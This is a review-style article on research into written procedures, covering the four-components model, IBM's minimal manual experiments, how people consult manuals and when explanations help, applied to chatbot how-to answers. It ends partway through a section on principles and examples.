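# What research on instruction writing says about making AI-generated procedures usable

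## What a written procedure contains and how its success is measured

A written procedure is an ordered set of steps that a person follows to reach a stated goal, such as a recipe, the assembly sheet in a furniture box, or the manual page on setting a timer. Since the 1980s, psychologists and specialists in technical communication (the trade of writing manuals and help texts) have studied which features of procedures help people finish a task, mostly by watching people use a manual to do one. People now also get procedures for almost any goal from AI chatbots. Developers tend to judge these by having a person or another AI model read them and rate how good they look, and rarely by watching someone follow them.

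A procedure can read well and still leave its reader stuck. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, tested language models on 7,000 how-to goals taken from web pages. One goal was to make spiced nuts with a crisp candy glaze in a Crock Pot, an electric slow cooker. A model's answer ran roughly like this:

1. Put the nuts in the pot.
2. Add the butter, sugar and spices.
3. Cook on low, stirring now and then, until the glaze thickens.
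4. Move the nuts to racks to cool.
5. Lay waxed paper over them, leave them for some hours, check that they are dry and crisp, and serve.

Nothing here is plainly false, and a cook who makes glazed nuts every winter could probably manage with these steps. Someone who has never made them cannot tell whether step 3 takes twenty minutes or three hours, or whether the lid belongs on the pot. In the web recipe behind the test, the cook preheats the pot, cooks the coated nuts under the lid on high for 15 minutes, then takes the lid off, switches to low and stirs occasionally for two to three hours. Chang and colleagues class the missing times and settings as a critical failure, a fault that keeps the reader from the goal or makes the steps unusable.

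### The four components

*The four components of a procedure* (Van der Meij and Gellevij, 2004) offers a scheme for judging which parts the answer should have had. Van der Meij and Gellevij remarked that procedures are central to most manuals, but that researchers still knew surprisingly little about what they consist of. Their scheme draws on systems theory and rhetoric and has four parts, all of which appear in the recipe.

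| Component | What it covers | In the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the reader will have at the end | Nuts with a crisp glaze |
| Prerequisite states | What has to be true before a step can work | A pot already hot from 15 to 20 minutes on high |
| Actions and reactions | What the reader does, and what the device or material does in return | Stir in the sugar; it blends in completely |
| Unwanted states | What can go wrong, with warnings beforehand and fixes afterwards | A glaze that stays sticky (neither the model nor the web recipe covers this) |

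The model's answer has a goal and a list of actions. The only reaction it describes during cooking is the glaze thickening. It includes a check for crispness near the end, when the pot is already off. It doesn't mention any prerequisite or unwanted states.

David Farkas, a technical communication scholar, had worked out a similar analysis of states in 1999. As Graham (2000) summarises it in *Understanding Minimalism*, a procedure moves the reader from one state to the next through human actions, system actions and outside events. A writer can also describe the interim states between the starting state and the desired one. A state check is a sentence that tells the reader what should be visible or true after a step. For example, if a recipe says that the sugar should have disappeared into the butter, a reader who can still see sugar learns of the problem immediately instead of three hours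 later. Error-recovery information is text that helps the reader notice the mistake, understand its cause and correct it.

Van der Meij and Gellevij derived design guidelines for each component from the research of the time and occasionally compared them with a sample of 104 real manuals. A year later, Steehouder and Van der Meij (2005) presented the scheme again in *Designing and evaluating procedural instructions with the four components model*, and included job aids, route directions and medicine prescriptions among the texts that have procedures at their core. The scheme is useful for analyzing procedures, but a component's presence in it is not evidence that adding that component will help a given reader. Finding that out requires an experiment and a decision about what to measure.

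### Three outcomes and how to count them

Researchers distinguish three outcomes. First performance is doing the task with the instructions at hand. Later performance is doing the same task again without them. Transfer is doing a new, related task, such as glazing popcorn on a stove after using instructions for glazing nuts. Which outcome matters depends on the reader. Hardly anyone needs to remember how to assemble a wardrobe, but a nurse who looks up a pump setting every morning would be better off learning it.

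The outcomes can pull against each other. Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, put 32 students in front of a simulated video recorder, with four tasks of 14 steps each. In one condition the students read a single step, carried it out, and then saw the next. In the other they read three or four steps at once, and the text vanished before they could act. After each task they wrote down what they remembered of the text and then did the task again without it. These are the averages for the shorter of the two texts in the experiment:

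| | One step at a time | Three or four steps at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the steps, with instructions | 48 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Steps with an error, with instructions | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Time for the task, without instructions | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Steps with an error, without instructions | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Single steps did clearly better in the first round, but larger portions did better later in the same session, so measuring only the first round would have missed the reversal. The later advantage was smaller, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention.

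The usual measures are completion, time, errors, and time lost to errors. Together they make up task success, meaning whether the person reaches the goal and how much time and how many errors it takes. The results depend on how each is measured. Duggan and Payne counted the steps on which a student went wrong, so five wrong buttons on one step counted as one error. In the second round, the experimenter told anyone stuck for 30 seconds what to press, so everybody finished and completion rates could not differ. A wrong button on the simulator only made a beep, but on a real recorder it would often have changed the settings, and the student would have had to work out how to undo the change. Duggan and Payne point this out, and think that a small difference in errors could then become a large difference in time.

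Errors take up 25 to 50% of learning time, according to Hans van der Meij's 1995 overview of manual design, as Graham summarises it. The figure comes from people learning software and is best treated as rough. Counting errors is a poor way to measure their effect, because one error may take two seconds to undo while another may end the attempt.

Completion time can be a misleading measure of how well instructions work, because an early difference may not last. In *Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks*, Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone (2007) had 80 students learn to tie two macramé knots. One group studied the instructions for three and a half minutes before touching the cords. A second group first tried for three and a half minutes with only pictures of the finished knot, and then got the instructions. A third had the cords and instructions together from the start, and a fourth got only the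 pictures. The third group was fastest, followed by those who read first, those who tried first, and those without instructions, though some differences between groups next to each other in this ranking were too small to be sure of. A week later, with only the pictures, all four groups took about equally long.

But the researchers subtracted the time people spent looking at the instructions, so the readers' three and a half minutes of study did not count, while the other group's three and a half minutes of fumbling did. This choice may explain part of the advantage of reading first. In practice, time spent reading adds to the total time needed to tie a knot. The analysis also left out the few people who never got the knot right, so it compares speeds only among those who succeeded. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone suspect that the groups did not differ a week later because the knots were too easy,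 and they leave transfer to further experiments.

### How people read instructions when nobody makes them

In both experiments, the researchers decided when most participants could read the instructions. When people can choose, they usually look at instructions only once they no longer know, or cannot guess, what to do next, according to earlier research by Franck Ganier that Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone cite. *Should Computers Be Easy To Use?* (2023), a critique of the ideal of simple software, describes the "paradox of the active user", a term John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson used in 1987, in which people make no progress with a program because they would rather tinker with it than read. Carroll had seen this impatience firsthand while watching trainees learn word processors at IBM.

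Later studies of people at work mostly agree. Novick and Ward (2006), in *Why don't people read the manual?*, interviewed 25 computer users and found that they avoided both paper manuals and online help, and instead asked a colleague or experimented. Few had a paper manual for the programs they used most, and none missed it. They complained that they could not find their way around online help, did not know which search terms to use, and found the explanation disappointing when they did reach the right page.

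A year later, Novick and Elizalde (2007), in *Toward a more accurate view of when and how people seek help*, added direct observation of 11 people at their workplaces to 40 interviews. People encountered a problem about every 75 minutes and typically spent about a minute looking for a solution. They lost much more time on tasks where they noticed no problem but used a slow method because they didn't know a more direct one. A completion rate would count those tasks as successes.

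Manuals for household products also seem to go unread. In *Life is too short to RTFM*, Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016) collected questionnaires from 170 people over seven years and followed another 15 through diaries and interviews. Most people did not read the manuals. Younger people read them less than middle-aged and older people did, and people with more education read them less than those with less.

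Brigit van Loggem thinks the idea that nobody reads documentation is exaggerated. *'Nobody reads the documentation'* (van Loggem, 2014) gathered ten earlier survey results in which between 57% and 99% of respondents said they had consulted the documentation for some product. In van Loggem's own survey, 69 students and 30 professionals had imaginary cents to spend on sources of information about software. All of the professionals and 85% of the students spent some on the manual or the help system. But documentation of every kind, including books, received only 40% of the professionals' spending and 26% of the students'. Most of the rest went to searching online and asking somebody.

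These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Someone who has opened a manual at least once may still ignore manuals nearly all the time. Some of the evidence may also be unreliable, since Novick and Elizalde found interviews, and probably surveys, less reliable than watching people, and van Loggem's respondents were only imagining what they would do. The studies do disagree about education, since van Loggem's highly educated professionals were keener on documentation than the students. But those professionals worked with specialised scientific software, while Blackler and colleagues asked about things people have at home. People seem to read documentation when a product looks too hard to use without it.

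Getting users to read more may not help by itself. In an experiment for the thesis *Supporting novice application users in learning by trial and error*, 22 beginners worked with the layout program Publisher. A tutorial built around the help system made them consult it significantly more, but apparently did not make them better at the tasks. They switched between reading and trying things out, which seemed to help them. In *Shaping thought through action*, Lundin (2020) found that some participants searched and read the manual but still could not do the task.

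Readers who open the instructions only when stuck are already in the middle of the task, quite possibly in an unwanted state. A procedure that begins from a clean start and assumes that every step works does not describe their situation. Chatbots remove one of the old complaints, the need for a search term, because users can describe the trouble in ordinary words. The explanation they get back may still be as disappointing as before.

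### How-to requests and how chatbots learn to answer them

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. How-to advice made up about 8.5%, according to Chang and colleagues, who cite the paper. It is part of a larger category, practical guidance, which also includes tutoring, health and fitness advice, and creative ideas. A co-author's post, *ChatGPT really does offer mundane...*, reports that practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, and tutoring and teaching for 10.2%, or more than 260 million messages a day. If the 8.5% is a share of the same total, how-to requests came to over 200 million a day in 2025.

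The 8.5% figure probably underestimates how often people ask for a procedure. The study counts cooking and recipes under seeking information, so it would put the glazed nuts request there, and it would count a request for an exercise routine under fitness. Usage has since grown to more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which still lists practical guidance among the leading uses.

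A chatbot starts as a language model trained to continue text, and developers then train it further to make its answers useful. Much of this further training has relied on rater preference. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the one that looks better, without carrying out either. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a given request. They usually fit the scores to predict how often raters would pick one answer over another. Raters should split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and should choose the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap widens. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

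Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that take another model's output and written criteria and return a grade or a verdict. An LLM judge is cheap and fast, and what it checks depends on the criteria. Chang and colleagues warn that a judge asked which output is better in general can give too much weight to surface qualities such as coherence, and so miss whether the whole sequence of steps would work. They had their own judge check for critical failures instead.

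A rater comparing two recipes for glazed nuts will notice a missing lid setting only if they know the dish or try to cook it. An execution test, in which people carry out the procedure and researchers record the results, would catch the omission, but each test takes a slow cooker, a bag of nuts and most of an afternoon. Developers can often test computer code by having a machine run it, but no machine does this for instructions on a kitchen faucet or a tax return. This is a large part of why preference became the usual signal for this kind of answer, even though in recent experiments the plans people preferred helped them no more than other plans did.

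## The minimal manual experiments

Most of the trainees John Carroll watched at IBM in the early 1980s were office workers who had to teach themselves. Carroll recalls in *Creating Minimalist Instruction* that smaller computers did not earn vendors enough to pay for in-person training, so new users got a self-instruction manual instead. The manual took them through drills in a fixed order, but they kept straying from it. *The Minimal Manual* (Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues, 1987) describes learners who tried a procedure as soon as a preview mentioned it, which could change the state of the machine so that the real exercise no longer worked. One learner complained, "I want to do something, not learn how to do everything." Manual writers often responded by adding text, such as a warning to read everything before doing anything, which made the manual thicker and gave people more to skip.

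Carroll's group developed minimalist instruction in response. The 1987 paper has three principles: start learners on real tasks immediately, give them little to read, and help them notice and undo their mistakes. *Assessment of the minimalist approach to computer user documentation* (Van der Meij and Lazonder, 1993) lists short, self-contained chapters as a fourth. Carroll doesn't consider brevity the main idea, despite the name. In *Minimalism Revisited*, a 2013 interview with Bleiel, he described short text more as a consequence of keeping out of the learner's way than as a principle.

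### From cards to a manual

The group's first attempt was a set of unordered cards with about an eighth as much text as the commercial manual they replaced. Each card stated one goal, such as typing something or quitting work, gave hints for reaching it, described checkpoints, and explained how to recover from errors. The cards left out prerequisites but were otherwise close to the four-component scheme that Van der Meij and Gellevij published almost twenty years later.

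People with the cards learned in less than half the time, spent less than a third as long reading, and made half as many errors. On a transfer test afterwards, they got 50% more done in half the time. But some of them asked for a proper manual, so the research group decided to write one.

The researchers started from the commercial manual for the Displaywriter, IBM's word-processing machine, and cut it to 45 pages, less than a quarter of its length. In the commercial manual, learners created their first document on page 70, and its text described office document processing. In the minimal manual, they typed a letter after seven pages. The researchers replaced chapter titles like "Menus, Messages, and Helps" with ones like "Printing Something on Paper". They cut the welcome chapter and all previews, reviews, repetition and drills. They also cut the index and the troubleshooting appendix, because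 they had never seen a learner use either successfully in a training manual and had seen many errors when people tried.

They also left parts of some steps for learners to work out. The manual did not say which disk drive to use when the screen showed it, so learners had to look up from the page. It introduced the cursor keys with an invitation to try them and see what they did. Most chapters ended with a section called "On Your Own", which suggested further work, such as making more corrections to the same letter. The group put short remedies for common mistakes next to the steps where those mistakes tended to happen.

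Carroll and colleagues then watched about 20 learners use drafts of the manual, for two to eight hours each. Their rule was to prefer cutting text when fixing a problem, though they admitted that this can be very hard. Most of the repairs they describe in detail made the text longer. For example, learners could not see why a document needed a name before it existed, so the group added almost half a page that compared this to naming a baby before the birth. The group had also hoped that learners would discover for themselves how to revise a document, but they didn't, so the manual had to break the task down.

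Another repair mainly changed the order of a sentence. A draft told learners to turn the system off, but to be sure to remove all diskettes first. People seemed to be switching off before they had read the second half. The revised sentence began with the diskettes and explained that removing them first would avoid damage. The draft was short, correct and about a real task, and the group discovered the fault only by watching someone follow it. Carroll did not think the principles were enough to produce a manual either. In his 1990 book *The Nurnberg Funnel*, quoted in EduTech Wiki's *Minimalist instruction*, he wrote that there is no theory from which a writer could deduce one.

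### The two experiments at IBM

For the first experiment, Carroll and colleagues set up test rooms as an office and rerouted coworkers' telephones so that participants had calls to answer. Nineteen people took part, most of them professional secretaries or typists. Ten got the minimal manual and nine got the commercial one. They spent up to three working days teaching themselves the Displaywriter and did eight tasks along the way, from a one-page letter to a report with running headers. During the tasks they could consult the manual or call a help line staffed by an expert who did not know the aim of the experiment.

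The minimal manual group needed 40% less time to learn and completed 2.7 times as many subtasks, which were single features or corrections such as a centred heading or a moved paragraph. The gap in subtasks was this large partly because some people with the commercial manual ran out of time and never attempted the harder tasks. On the three basic tasks, which allow a fairer comparison, the minimal manual group completed 50% more subtasks. That result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, meaning that if the manuals were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

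Both groups used the same additional manual, an ordinary one, for much of the advanced material. People who had started with the minimal manual got through that material faster too, so their advantage apparently carried over.

People worked in groups of two or three with the same manual and sometimes solved problems together, but the analysis counted each person as a separate case, which makes the results look firmer than they are. Prior experience is a less likely explanation for the minimal manual's advantage. Nine participants turned out to have used word processors for more than three months, but five of them were in the commercial manual group.

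The second experiment was meant to find out why the minimal manual worked better. Thirty-two people took part in four groups of eight, with two groups using each manual. For each manual, one group learned "by the book", with three hours to study the manual and two hours for six tasks. The other group got the tasks immediately and learned while doing them. An observer sat beside each participant for all five hours and noted what they did.

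| Manual and way of learning | Subtasks completed | Minutes until the first printout |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, by the book | 11.4 | 42.7 |
| Minimal, while doing | 13.6 | 56.3 |
| Commercial, by the book | 4.8 | 72.6 |
| Commercial, while doing | 11.0 | 53.8 |

Overall, people with the minimal manual completed 58% more subtasks. On the first three tasks, they completed nearly twice as many per minute. How people learned mattered almost as much as which manual they used, since those who learned while doing completed 52% more subtasks than those who learned by the book.

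Most of the minimal manual's advantage over the commercial manual came from the people who learned by the book. The advantage was much smaller among those who had a real task from the start, and in that condition the commercial manual's readers printed their first document slightly sooner. Carroll and colleagues noticed that many of the differences were clearer in the by-the-book condition, but people varied so much that eight per group were too few to settle whether the manual matters less to someone who already has a task. If it does, a good part of its benefit came from getting people to begin real work. Someone who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle has usually begun already, so they may benefit less.

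The minimal manual also worked better for looking things up, although it had no index. By-the-book learners in both groups looked back at earlier pages about 21 times each. With the minimal manual they found what they needed 10 times, and with the commercial one fewer than 6. Seventeen people consulted the system's reference library, which no task required, and 13 of them had the commercial manual. The minimal manual group also made about 20% fewer errors, though this difference could be due to chance.

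Later accounts describe these results slightly inaccurately. Van der Meij and Lazonder open their paper by claiming that a minimal manual teaches people in 40% less time and with 58% better retention. The 40% comes from the first experiment and the 58% from the second, in which people did the tasks on the same day with the manual beside them. Neither experiment tested what people remembered later.

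### Was it only a better second draft?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they had built the minimal manual from the commercial one. In 1991 the psychologist Raymond Nickerson objected that learners might have done better with it only because it was a second attempt. Anyone who rewrites a manual after watching people struggle with the old one will probably improve it, whatever principles they follow.

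Van der Meij and Lazonder wrote two manuals from scratch at the same time, both for the word processor WordPerfect 5.1. They modelled the minimal manual on Carroll's and the conventional one on a best-selling tutorial. They gave both manuals the same layout, had the same three experts review them, and revised them after trials with learners. The minimal manual had 28 pages and just under 4,000 words. The conventional one had twice as many pages and almost three times as many words.

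The sections on searching for a word show what the minimal manual leaves out. The conventional manual begins with reasons for searching and explains that a search can run forwards or backwards. The minimal manual states the goal in one sentence, and its first step puts the cursor at the beginning of the file. A search from there can only run forwards, so the learner doesn't need the distinction yet.

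The participants were 25 volunteers aged 17 to 63, most of whom had spent less than ten hours at a computer. Each worked through one of the manuals for up to six hours and then took an unexpected one-hour test.

| Average per person | Minimal manual | Conventional manual |
|---|---|---|
| File-management tasks done correctly | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| Word-processing tasks done correctly | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Training time | 227 minutes | 261 minutes |

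The differences in task success were statistically significant, but the difference in training time was not. Some people in both groups took twice as long as others, which makes the 34-minute gap between the groups hard to distinguish from chance. So the experiment reproduced Carroll's result for task success but left the saving in learning time uncertain.

The minimal manual mostly made its readers faster. Of the tasks they attempted, both groups correctly completed nearly all the file-management tasks and about 80% of the word-processing tasks. The minimal manual's readers completed more tasks in the hour, partly because they lost less time to errors. The test also had five transfer tasks, such as altering a footnote, which neither manual covered. Almost nobody completed them, so it remains unknown whether either manual prepared people better for unfamiliar tasks.

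The experiment also dealt with a second problem. Carroll's participants could consult their manuals during the tasks, so those with the minimal manual might have done better because it taught them more, or only because it was easier to look things up in. Van der Meij and Lazonder also allowed this but recorded each consultation. Readers of the minimal manual consulted it less often than the other group consulted theirs, and did no better than that group when they did, so their lead came from what they had learned beforehand.

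This answers Nickerson fairly well. But the same two researchers were responsible for both manuals and had predicted which one would do better, so the conventional manual may not have been as good as its best defender would have made it.

Ramsay and Oatley (1992), in *Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch*, also wrote a new manual rather than reworking an existing one. It covered e-mail on the Unix operating system and used information from experts and beginners. They tested it against a commercial manual with 30 novices. The minimal manual had about 13% as many pages as the commercial one. People learned 30% faster with it, did significantly better on individual subtasks, and were more often satisfied.

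But the manual they tested was their seventh version, revised using what they had learned from novices. Some of its advantage may come from those revisions rather than the minimal design, which is Nickerson's worry in another form. Carroll would probably reply that repeated testing is part of the method. The distinction still matters for someone trying to improve a chatbot's instructions, because a prompt can ask for short, task-centred steps but cannot supply what the writers learned from testing six earlier versions.

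### Brevity, inference and exploration

A minimal manual is shorter than an ordinary one and also leaves more for the reader to work out. To separate the two, Black, Carroll and McGuigan (1987), in *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective*, compared four manuals for a word processor:

- The skeletal version gave only the essential information.
- The inferential version left learners to infer some of that information.
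- The rehearsal version added opportunities to go over what the skeletal version stated.
- The lengthy version added explanations and descriptions that were not essential.

People learned best with the inferential version, particularly when the tasks were realistic. The shorter length seems to have helped too, since *End-user training* (Wiedenbeck, Zila and McConnell, 1995) reports that Black and colleagues found separate benefits from the length and from the gaps.

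Readers can fill a gap in instructions only if something nearby provides the answer. Carroll's group could leave out which disk drive to use because the screen displayed it. The chatbot's recipe for glazed nuts left out times and settings that a beginner can't work out from looking at a slow cooker.

Carroll's group also expected learners to benefit from setting their own goals, and the "On Your Own" sections were meant to let them do so. This idea has less support. In the second IBM experiment, most people tried these sections in the first four chapters, but very few tried any after that.

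Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a 12-page minimal manual for HyperCard, a program for combining text and graphics on linked cards. They made three versions that differed only in the practice. One version set exercises with a definite result. Another had learners invent their own practice, with a few questions to point them towards useful goals. The third combined the two. The participants were 51 students with a good deal of computer experience. Afterwards they did 14 tasks with only a one-page summary in place of the manual.

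Both groups with set exercises were faster and more accurate than the group that only explored. They also did better on the five tasks that went beyond the manual, such as copying an irregularly shaped picture when the manual had covered copying only for text. One argument for exploration had been that it would help with such tasks. The exercise group spent about 17 minutes less on practice than the exploration group. Because the rest of the manual was the same for everyone, this experiment gives much clearer evidence about a single feature than comparisons of whole manuals do.

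### What held up

Van der Meij, Karreman and Steehouder reviewed this research in *Drie decennia computerhandleidingen voor beginners* (2008) and published an English review, *Three decades of research and professional practice on printed software tutorials*, in 2009. In the 2008 paper, they were surprised that minimalism had been tested so little when companies such as Apple, IBM and Microsoft had adopted it. They counted only a few replications outside the Netherlands that compared a minimal manual with a control manual, including Ramsay and Oatley's. The minimal manual did better in all of these and in two Dutch replications.

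That record is good but short, and one of the replications was never published. It also depends on what counts as a replication. Wiedenbeck and colleagues mention two studies, one by Lorne Olfman and one by Davis and Bostrom, that found no significant difference between training through exploration and more traditional instruction. These studies tested only the exploration part of Carroll's proposal, which did badly elsewhere.

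Van der Meij and colleagues favour set exercises for practice. In a 2000 study by Wiedenbeck and two other colleagues, learners finished almost all of the exercises and got 88% of them right. They ignored about 7% of the open invitations to explore and only partly followed another 34%. In a Dutch study from 2001, people were again more willing to do exercises but did not learn more from them. Set exercises reliably get people to practise, but the evidence that they improve learning is more mixed.

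The experiments by Carroll, by van der Meij and Lazonder, and by Ramsay and Oatley had 106 participants in total. With groups this small, only large effects are likely to reach statistical significance, so the published figures are probably higher than the typical benefit. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because researchers in three countries got the same result with different software.

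It is less clear which change caused the improvement, because the comparisons of whole manuals altered length, order, tasks, wording and error-recovery text together. Someone who adopts all of these changes can expect an improvement, but there is much less evidence for adopting only one. A few experiments isolated single features. Black and colleagues' experiment covers brevity and inference, and Wiedenbeck's covers practice. Two more, which van der Meij and colleagues describe, compared the same minimal manual with and without error-recovery text.

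The learners were also unusual by today's standards. They were new to computers, and some found it odd that a document should have a name. Carroll told Bleiel he could hardly believe such basic ideas still gave anybody trouble. The learners were also being taught a program they might use every working day, whereas many people who ask a chatbot for instructions want to do something once. Carroll and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not extend beyond clerical workers learning word processing.

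The biggest obstacle to applying these results to chatbots is that the minimal manuals were compared with manuals that were much slower to reach the task. The one Carroll used for comparison was more than 180 pages long, and learners did not create a document until page 70. A chatbot usually reaches the first step within a few lines. The experiments are good evidence for removing material that delays the task, which in a chatbot's answer might be a general introduction or a list of unrequested alternatives, but they are not evidence that cutting an answer from eight steps to five would help.

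## Goals, starting conditions and explanations

Carroll's group cut the minimal manual heavily but kept more than a list of actions. Before the learner pressed any keys, the chapter on typing a first letter described what they were about to make, then told anyone who had switched off the machine since the last chapter to turn it on again and put the program disk back in. The group also lengthened some sentences to give a reason. For example, the revised passage on naming a document explained that the name works like the label on a file folder and is used to find the document later.

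The goal, the starting condition and the reason make a procedure longer, and people in a hurry may skip them. Researchers have therefore tested which of these additions help people do the task and where in the text they belong.

### What to put first

In *The processing of organizational and component step information in written directions* (1987), the psychologist Peter Dixon timed people as they read directions for drawing simple figures, with the same content in different orders. People read faster when the directions named the figure, such as a wine glass, before listing its shapes. When the shapes came first, readers had to remember them without knowing what they would form, or guess. Stating the goal first adds one line and seems to make the steps after it easier to take in.

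Conditions are harder to place. In an earlier paper, *Plans and written directions for complex tasks* (1982), Dixon had people read directions for operating a piece of equipment. They were faster when the action came before its condition. Dixon took this to mean that people build a plan around the action and fit everything else to it.

A writer who cared only about reading time would therefore put the action first. The IBM draft did this by putting the instruction to turn the system off before the part about the disks. Printing that part in capital letters apparently did not help, and learners who switched off too early faced what Carroll and colleagues call complicated side effects.

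The two findings are compatible, because Dixon measured how long people took to read, while Carroll and colleagues watched people who acted before they had finished reading. Carroll and colleagues did not report how many of their 20 or so learners switched off too early, or run a controlled comparison of the two versions. But putting the condition last may ruin a disk, which is worse than the slight delay in reading that putting it first may cause. Someone descaling a coffee machine should read about taking out the water filter before they read about pouring in the descaler.

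### Explaining how a device works

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) hypothesized that an explanation of how a device works helps users only if they can work out the steps from it. They noted that many people think such knowledge is useless to users, since almost anyone can call overseas without knowing how the telephone network works. They also described an equally strong intuition that it must be valuable.

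In their first experiment, 40 people learned to operate a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and some lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half first learned that the panel fired the phasers on the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*. A diagram and some text showed how power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and how the selector connected one accumulator to the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the explanation before continuing. The other half got no explanation.

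All participants then practised the same ten procedures until they could do each one correctly three times in a row. Two of the procedures were for a working device and eight were for a device with a failed part. A command to fire with the main accumulator could therefore require any of five sequences, depending on the state of the device. The participants took two tests from memory on the same day and a third a week later.

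| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Shortcuts taken where one existed, a week later | 48% | 16% |

Kieras and Bovair had deliberately included unnecessary steps in some of the procedures, which made the shortcuts possible. For example, one procedure required the whole firing sequence even though an unlit booster light already showed that the phasers could not fire. People who knew what the light meant often skipped the useless steps.

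However, people spent about 19 minutes learning the explanation and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have needed about fifteen procedures to make up the time. Most of the saving came from three procedures: the first one, and the first two in which an accumulator had failed and people had to switch to the other.

The explanation also seems to have encouraged one kind of mistake, in which people wrongly concluded that the device could not work and so did not press a firing button. This mistake made up 28% of the errors in the group that received the explanation, compared with 5% in the other group.

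Kieras and Bovair then tested their hypothesis more directly by giving ten students no procedures. The five who had studied the explanation needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the other five began with an easier procedure that takes five actions, and they needed 26 on average. Students without the explanation often pressed buttons that could not have worked, for instance because the power was off. By the final round, both groups were about equally efficient, so the explanation had mainly saved people from trial and error.

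The *Star Trek* story might have helped simply by making the task more fun. Kieras (1984) tested this in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* with 30 students, who again had to find the procedures themselves. One group got the story and the diagram of power flow. A second got the same diagram with duller names for the parts and no story. A third read about the physics of phasers, including antimatter and dilithium crystals, but wasn't told what each control did. The fourth got no explanation.

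| What people studied | Average number of actions tried |
|---|---|
| Controls and power flow, with the story | 6.3 |
| Controls and power flow, without the story | 6.3 |
| Story and physics only | 17.7 |
| Nothing | 24.3 |

The story had no reliable effect, but knowing which control opened which path helped. The last two groups had only five people each, so a modest benefit from the physics could have gone undetected. However, the physics text was about as long as the others and came with its own diagram and quiz, so the amount of material is unlikely to explain the large gap.

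The psychologist Lynne Reder found a similar difference with text about operating system commands. Extra material that illustrated how to write the commands helped both beginners and experienced users, but extra material on basic concepts and when they applied produced no reliable improvement.

These results suggest judging an explanation in a chatbot's answer by whether it helps the reader carry out the procedure. Someone restarting their home internet may benefit from knowing that the connection comes through the modem and then the router, because they can then work out which one to switch on first and which lights to check if the connection fails. An explanation of how Wi-Fi encodes data would not help them.

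### When background information makes no difference

Other researchers have added explanations to instructions and found little benefit. The technical communication researchers Karreman and Steehouder reviewed the conflicting results in the journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing*. Dixon and two colleagues found in 1993 that background information did not improve performance, although people remembered the actions better afterwards. Nicole Ummelen found in 1997 that background information made no difference while people had the manual, but helped when they later had to do the task without the manual. Karreman and Steehouder's own experiment with a telephone manual, published in 2000, showed no effect.

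They explained the pattern by distinguishing between knowing what to do and knowing how the system works internally. In their account, people rely on the steps, remembered or written, as long as these are clear and complete, and use their knowledge of the system only when a step is missing or vague. Ummelen's participants had probably forgotten some steps by the time they had to work without the manual, while the people with the telephone always had the steps in front of them. The account also fits Kieras and Bovair's experiments, in which people either worked from memory or never received any steps.

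If this is right, an explanation should help people who have to work out a procedure by themselves. Karreman and Steehouder tested this with 48 students in Canada and four imaginary devices on a computer screen, including a vacuum cleaner and an alarm system. Each device had ten buttons, and students had to press six of them in the right order. Before trying a device, they read about 350 words on either how it worked or its price, colours and warranty. Students needed 5.6 attempts on average after reading how a device worked and 5.8 after reading the marketing text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

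This seems to contradict Kieras's result, but the tasks differed in two ways that probably matter. In Karreman and Steehouder's study, the display named the correct button after every wrong press, so students could learn the sequence without understanding anything. They had also worded the explanations to avoid revealing the order of the buttons, whereas Kieras's participants could derive much of the order from the diagram, because power had to reach one part before it could flow to the next.

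The students then used the same devices again without any text, and some of the buttons had moved or been renamed. Having read how a device worked did not help overall, though it did help when the buttons had moved. When the buttons had stayed in place, students improved less after reading the explanation than after reading the marketing text, which Karreman and Steehouder found hard to account for. Because the effects went in both directions, this experiment is weak evidence that explanations help people adapt to a changed device.

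Explanations can also have drawbacks that a measure of task success would miss. *Some effects of system information in instructions for use* (2004) reports an experiment in which people read instructions and practised on a fictitious machine before doing several tasks. Those whose instructions included information about the system had a higher mental load while reading, found the text more difficult and had less confidence in their own ability, but they were faster on the tasks they completed correctly. For someone who already doubts that they can fix a dripping tap, the extra speed may not justify the harder reading and lower confidence.

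Karreman, Ummelen and Steehouder (2005), in *Procedural and declarative information in user instructions*, concluded that users are interested in explanatory information, but that nobody knew in which situations they read it or when it affects how well they do the task. Someone rating a chatbot's answer may therefore reward an explanation because it is interesting, even if it would not help them carry out the steps.

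Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation helps when a reader has to work out a step and can do so from the explanation. If a chatbot's steps are complete and match the reader's setup, an explanation will probably add little. But the steps often won't match, for example because the reader has a different version of the program and the menu item has another name. The reader then has to work out that step, and a short clause on what the menu item does could help them find its equivalent.

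### Principles and examples

Instructions that cover every case can be confusing in a particular case. Catrambone and Wachman (1992), in *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, studied this with a word processor that deleted text in an unusual way. The user put the cursor at the start of the text, chose the delete option, and typed the text's last character repeatedly until all of the text was highlighted. Each press extended the highlighting to the next occurrence of that character, so deleting "airplane" took one press of the letter e and deleting "telephone" took three.

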